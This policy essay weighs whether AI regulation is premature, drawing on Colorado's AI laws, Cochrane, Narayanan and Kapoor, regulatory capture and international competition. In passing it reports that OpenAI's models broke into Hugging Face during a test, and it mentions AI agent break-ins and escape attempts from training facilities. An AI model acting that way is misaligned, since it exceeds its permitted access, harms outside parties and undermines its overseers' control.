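Colorado's first AI law, signed in May 2024, never took effect. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state postponed its start from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and on April 27 a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the duty of care (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted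 Implications for Health Care*, 2026).

The new law passed the state senate by 34 votes to 1. It consists mostly of process rules, summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Developers must document the intended uses and known limits of software that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. A business that uses the software must tell people that it does. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the software's role, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before taking it to court.

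Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, that xAI's lawsuit might delay the new law, but in late November the law was still due to start on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado may also be repeating the EU's mistake, because the attorney general has until January 1, the day the duties begin, to issue rules on what businesses must tell people after an adverse decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and complained that the state had published no cost estimate. Consumer groups, including EPIC, want stronger rules.

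Both cases show the danger of writing detailed duties into a statute before anyone has worked out how to meet them. Neither proves that the original law was premature, since companies can also sue and lobby against a well-timed law. The danger is an argument against early restrictions and the heavier process rules, but also for early preparation, because someone has to write the standards.

### Benefits that nobody sees

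The economist John Cochrane objects to steering a new technology at all before its effects are known. When economists called in July 2026 for institutions to steer AI, he replied that he was glad no policymaker had steered the steam engine. He added, "Preemptive dirigisme [state direction of the economy] is killing tech in Europe", as quoted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

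Cochrane gave his reasons in a 2026 podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He accepts that AI can do harm, but compares it to early airplanes, which were also dangerous. No regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps, he says, and people fixed the problems as they arose. Economists normally expect anyone who proposes a regulation to identify a market failure, show that the rule would correct it and allow for the regulator's own mistakes. He thinks the signatories did none of this.

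He also thinks people underestimate benefits because they cannot picture them. When mechanical looms spread in Britain in the early 1800s, skilled weavers lost wages, but the textile industry grew, employed far more people and made clothes cheap. A government that had steered the loom's development to protect the weavers might have prevented these gains, and nobody would have known what they had missed.

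In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies without asking first, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He argues that if governments plan around every worst case, many of the best cases will never happen. He does allow precaution against harms that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

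Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI tool for diagnosing infections would save 200 lives a month, and a regulator holds it back for six months of tests. During the delay, 1,200 people die whom the tool would have saved, but their families will never know that. If she released the tool and it contributed to 50,000 deaths, everyone would know whom to blame. Even if the tests would remove the whole danger, the delay saves lives on average only if the chance of that disaster is above 1,200/50,000, or 2.4%. A regulator who fears for her job may order the delay when the chance is much lower.

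Fixing problems as they arise works well if the first problems are small. The United States passed its first federal law on air safety in 1926, more than twenty years after the Wrights flew. That was tolerable because an early crash killed only a few people, and engineers could learn from it before the next one. If AI helped start an epidemic, people would not have the same chance to learn from a small first failure. Fixing problems as they arise also fails if the remedy takes years to build.

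Cochrane's demand for a market failure is reasonable, and some AI risks meet it. Economists speak of a market failure when a company's choices harm outsiders who had no say in them. During a test, OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Liability law may correct some of this by making the developer pay for the damage, but only if the developer can afford it.

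Cochrane's case is stronger on jobs. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement, argues that steering must come first because companies are pursuing a kind of AI meant to displace people from meaningful work. Yet Cochrane could point to American unemployment of about 4%. The main contrary evidence in the podcast was an apparent decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and AI may not have caused it. Job losses also tend to show up in statistics while governments can still respond. So far this supports collecting good data and planning help for workers, but gives little support for limits on what AI may do.

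Even Cochrane praises one early measure, the American government's advance orders for COVID-19 vaccines, which sped up a remedy without holding back a technology. But he doubts that economists need encouragement to study AI, since they already write many papers about effects that nobody can yet know. This is one of the few objections that also apply to discussion, though writing too many papers does far less damage than an unnecessary ban.

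### Probabilities that nobody can know

Many arguments for restricting AI depend on an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these estimates are too poor to use. They argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways.

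- She can count similar past events, as car insurers do. There are no similar events for human extinction caused by AI.
- She can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. Nobody has such a theory of how AI and its governance will develop.
- She can offer her own judgment. This is all that remains for AI, and such judgments differ enormously.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If a policy, like the delay in the diagnosis example, makes sense only when the chance is above 2.4%, these forecasts are not enough to decide whether to adopt it.

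A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster estimates small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record over a whole career while giving a 1% chance to events whose true probability is one in a million.

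They conclude, partly on democratic grounds, that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who wants to ban open-weight models must be able to explain the danger to the people who would lose them, and cannot do so by citing a number based on a hunch.

One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, but the reader objected that they have no past cases or reliable theory for this claim either. The reader added that nobody can call the danger low without being able to estimate it. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

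Narayanan and Kapoor can appeal to the principle that anyone who wants to restrict freedom has to justify it. Many people share this political view, but it does not follow from any fact about AI. Someone who believes that people have a right not to face a deadly risk without their consent could instead hold that the developer has to justify the risk.

They also limit their criticism to estimates of extinction and similar catastrophes, and they support forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on the economy. Officials can count break-ins by AI agents and test whether a model helps novices in a laboratory. As in the two-period example, a cheap safeguard can be worthwhile whichever estimate is right.

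Bronwyn Howell draws a different lesson from the same ignorance in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. She argues that most AI regulation relies on risk management, in which officials list the possible harms, estimate them and require controls. That works for older software, which engineers designed to behave in precise ways. But generative AI varies endlessly and operates among people who also behave unpredictably, so some harms will be ones nobody listed. Howell considers some harm inevitable while society learns. She would write rules for particular uses, find ways to compensate victims and rely more on insurance.

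She is right that no checklist can include a danger nobody has imagined, but her alternatives have the same weakness. The Commission's 2021 proposal missed general-purpose models because it consisted of rules for particular uses. Insurers also need probabilities to set prices. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, likes the idea of compulsory insurance but does not see how the market would work without more historical data. Compensation is a sensible answer to a wrong medical bill or a leaked file, but after an epidemic the company responsible would probably be bankrupt long before it had paid everyone.

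Noticing harms early and being able to recover from them helps even when nobody has imagined those harms in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread slowly through society, as electricity did, and want governments to concentrate on resilience. They count most resilience measures as "no regret" policies, which would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. Examples include early-warning systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

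Critics of early action who cite Narayanan and Kapoor should notice that all of these are early actions. The two researchers oppose "nonproliferation", which means restricting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. In a 2026 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they list three features that should make people demand a stronger justification:

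- The measure responds to a harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It restricts people other than those who would do the harm, such as developers instead of attackers.
- It bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

A ban on open-weight models by emergency order would have all three features, while compulsory screening of DNA orders, which they support, has at most two. They also explain why governments neglect resilience even though both sides favor it. Resilience requires many agencies, hospitals, schools and companies to act together, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by signing an order.

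They are confident partly because they think organizations would trust an AI system with important tasks only after it had done minor ones well, so people would catch a badly behaved system early. The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument, because some of them happened while companies were still testing the models. The argument still holds for a bank deciding whether AI should approve loans, but not for the period before release.

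### Rules that suit the leading companies

Large companies sometimes ask for regulation because it will hurt their competitors more than it hurts them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November 2026 plan for federal AI legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to control it.

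Cochrane says AI companies might want this because keeping competitors out protects their investment. They have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models and data centers, and a new model stays valuable for perhaps six months before others catch up. Officials also depend on the industry for technical knowledge, as they do in banking, where he thinks the resulting rules always end up helping the banks.

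The cost of compliance can keep out competitors even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a compulsory assessment costs $5 million. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, but a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a market with only a few powerful companies is itself dangerous, because one failure or abuse affects everybody.

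A government can also use the rules for its own purposes. Cochrane expects that officials with the power to approve chatbots will start by checking what the chatbots say about a disputed election. This is a serious objection to requiring approval before release, because chatbots are a means of communication and the Chinese government already censors chatbots' answers on sensitive subjects.

A company's self-interest doesn't show that its proposal is wrong. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would apply to companies that had built a much stronger model, so it would not stop a start-up from entering the market. The compulsory tests are easier for developers to influence in their own favor. Lorica recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities got top grades. A tester whose income depends on the developer would also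 be tempted to be lenient. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organization with a long tradition of testing how products fail.

Exempting small developers, as California's SB 53 largely does, removes most of the burden on start-ups. But it also leaves a gap, since a small company may build a dangerous model cheaply. A government can narrow the gap by testing such models at public expense.

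Companies also influence rules by weakening them. A technology trade association campaigned against California's SB 1047, and business criticism helped end Colorado's first AI law. If a rule is suspect because companies support it, the absence of a rule they opposed is just as suspect. The danger of capture is greatest for licenses, compulsory approval and tests that developers pay for, and small for public research and for disclosure rules that apply only to large companies.

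### Restraint while rivals continue

If one country restrains its developers, the work may move to another, and the first country may lose both the benefits and its influence over safety. Cochrane says Americans can slow AI down at home but not in China. He welcomes the competition because it discourages governments from suppressing a technology to protect old industries.

The reaction to the slowdown calls of September 2026 seems to support him. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a news feature that shares the AI employees' title, reports that Beijing traced the calls to a "Cold War playbook" and said such fearmongering would only disrupt global AI governance. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

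Beijing responded with hostility but did not refuse to discuss limits. Amodei's essay had also said that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, so no Chinese official could be expected to welcome a slowdown on those terms. John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar that one side will slow down only if it believes the other will too. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which the rivals eventually began to discuss limits.

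The longer a country holds back its AI companies, the more of their lead it gives up. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. One two-month delay would leave them four months ahead, but three would use up the lead if their rivals kept their pace. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that rival states can match the best models within months. A country acting alone can therefore keep some of its lead through a short delay with a definite purpose, such as letting software companies fix their products, but not through an open-ended one.

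What a rule applies to also matters. A developer can avoid a country's limits on training models by training them elsewhere, but it must follow limits on selling them to reach customers in that country, wherever it is based. The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the European market, as Cooley notes. A company can still respond by not offering its product in Europe, so Europeans may lose benefits.

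The objection therefore applies mainly to restrictions that a single country places on its own AI development. Preparation does not depend on what rivals do, and some of it could make a later agreement possible. Neither government is likely to sign a limit on training unless it can detect large training runs in the other country, and engineers can work on detection before the politicians are ready to talk.

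### Doubt about the remedy

Unpredictable technology makes it harder to know both what the danger is and which measure will reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. A ban on open-weight models, for example, might keep attackers from using them, but it might also deprive defenders and independent researchers of them and leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

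A greater danger does not make up for doubt about whether a measure will work or backfire. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and that a measure would cut it to 8% if it works but raise it to 12% if it backfires. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is still 10%, so the measure achieves nothing on average. If the danger and the effects were all four times as large, the average would be 40%, the same as without the measure. But if the measure has a 75% chance of working, the average falls from 10% to 9%. Evidence about whether a measure works can therefore be more useful than another estimate of the danger.

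American policy on encryption in the 1990s shows how a plausible remedy can be wrong. The government feared that strong encryption would hide criminals' messages from the police. It restricted exports, proposed that all encryption include a means of access for officials, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and later presidential decisions undid most of this. Encryption does hinder the police, as the government feared, but officials misjudged how that harm compared with the benefits. Encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking, so the restrictions had held back a technology that now protects people from crime.

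Supporters of resilience face the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting competition among developers, including through open-weight models, but concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course, but that would be difficult because open release is irreversible.

Doubt about remedies is a reason to prefer measures that people can test on a small scale and reverse, and measures whose workings they already understand. A hospital that keeps offline backups knows fairly well what they will do in an attack, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of what a worldwide pause would do. Such doubt is not automatically a reason to do nothing, because the effects of doing nothing are uncertain too.

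### Signs of a premature measure

Under Narayanan and Kapoor's robustness test, a policy should still help, or at least do no harm, if its main assumptions turn out to be wrong. This test and the cases above suggest several signs that a measure is premature.

- **It helps in only one future.** A rule that makes sense only if AI soon becomes superintelligent will be a burden in every other case.
- **Nobody can say what it forbids.** Lorica asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a programmer who uses an AI agent to improve a training program. If the drafters cannot answer, companies cannot comply and officials cannot enforce the ban.
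- **It names a particular design.** Colorado's new law applies to software that influences important decisions, however it works. A rule tied to one type of machine or training method will probably age faster.
- **The duties begin before the instructions exist.** The EU had to delay its high-risk rules for this reason.
- **It has no way to end.** A temporary restriction should specify what evidence would lift it and who would decide.
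- **A lighter measure would do most of the work.** If filters remove 80% of a risk, a ban has to be justified by the remaining 20%.
- **It works only if rivals join in, and nobody has asked them.**

One sign that a measure is premature is rarely enough to reject it, and the risk of irreversible harm can outweigh several. A developer about to publish a model that might help people make pathogens may have to decide whether to go ahead without a precise definition of "help", because publication cannot be undone. A rule against a future ability that no test can yet detect is much harder to justify, since its drafters still have time to develop the test.

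The signs also distinguish between proposals that are often listed together. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and generally prefers existing law to new regulation. He doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on self-improving AI, but he supports security requirements for the places where companies train their models. Under such requirements, a company knows what to do, such as cutting off live Internet access, and these measures are useful against ordinary hackers even if no AI ever tries to escape.
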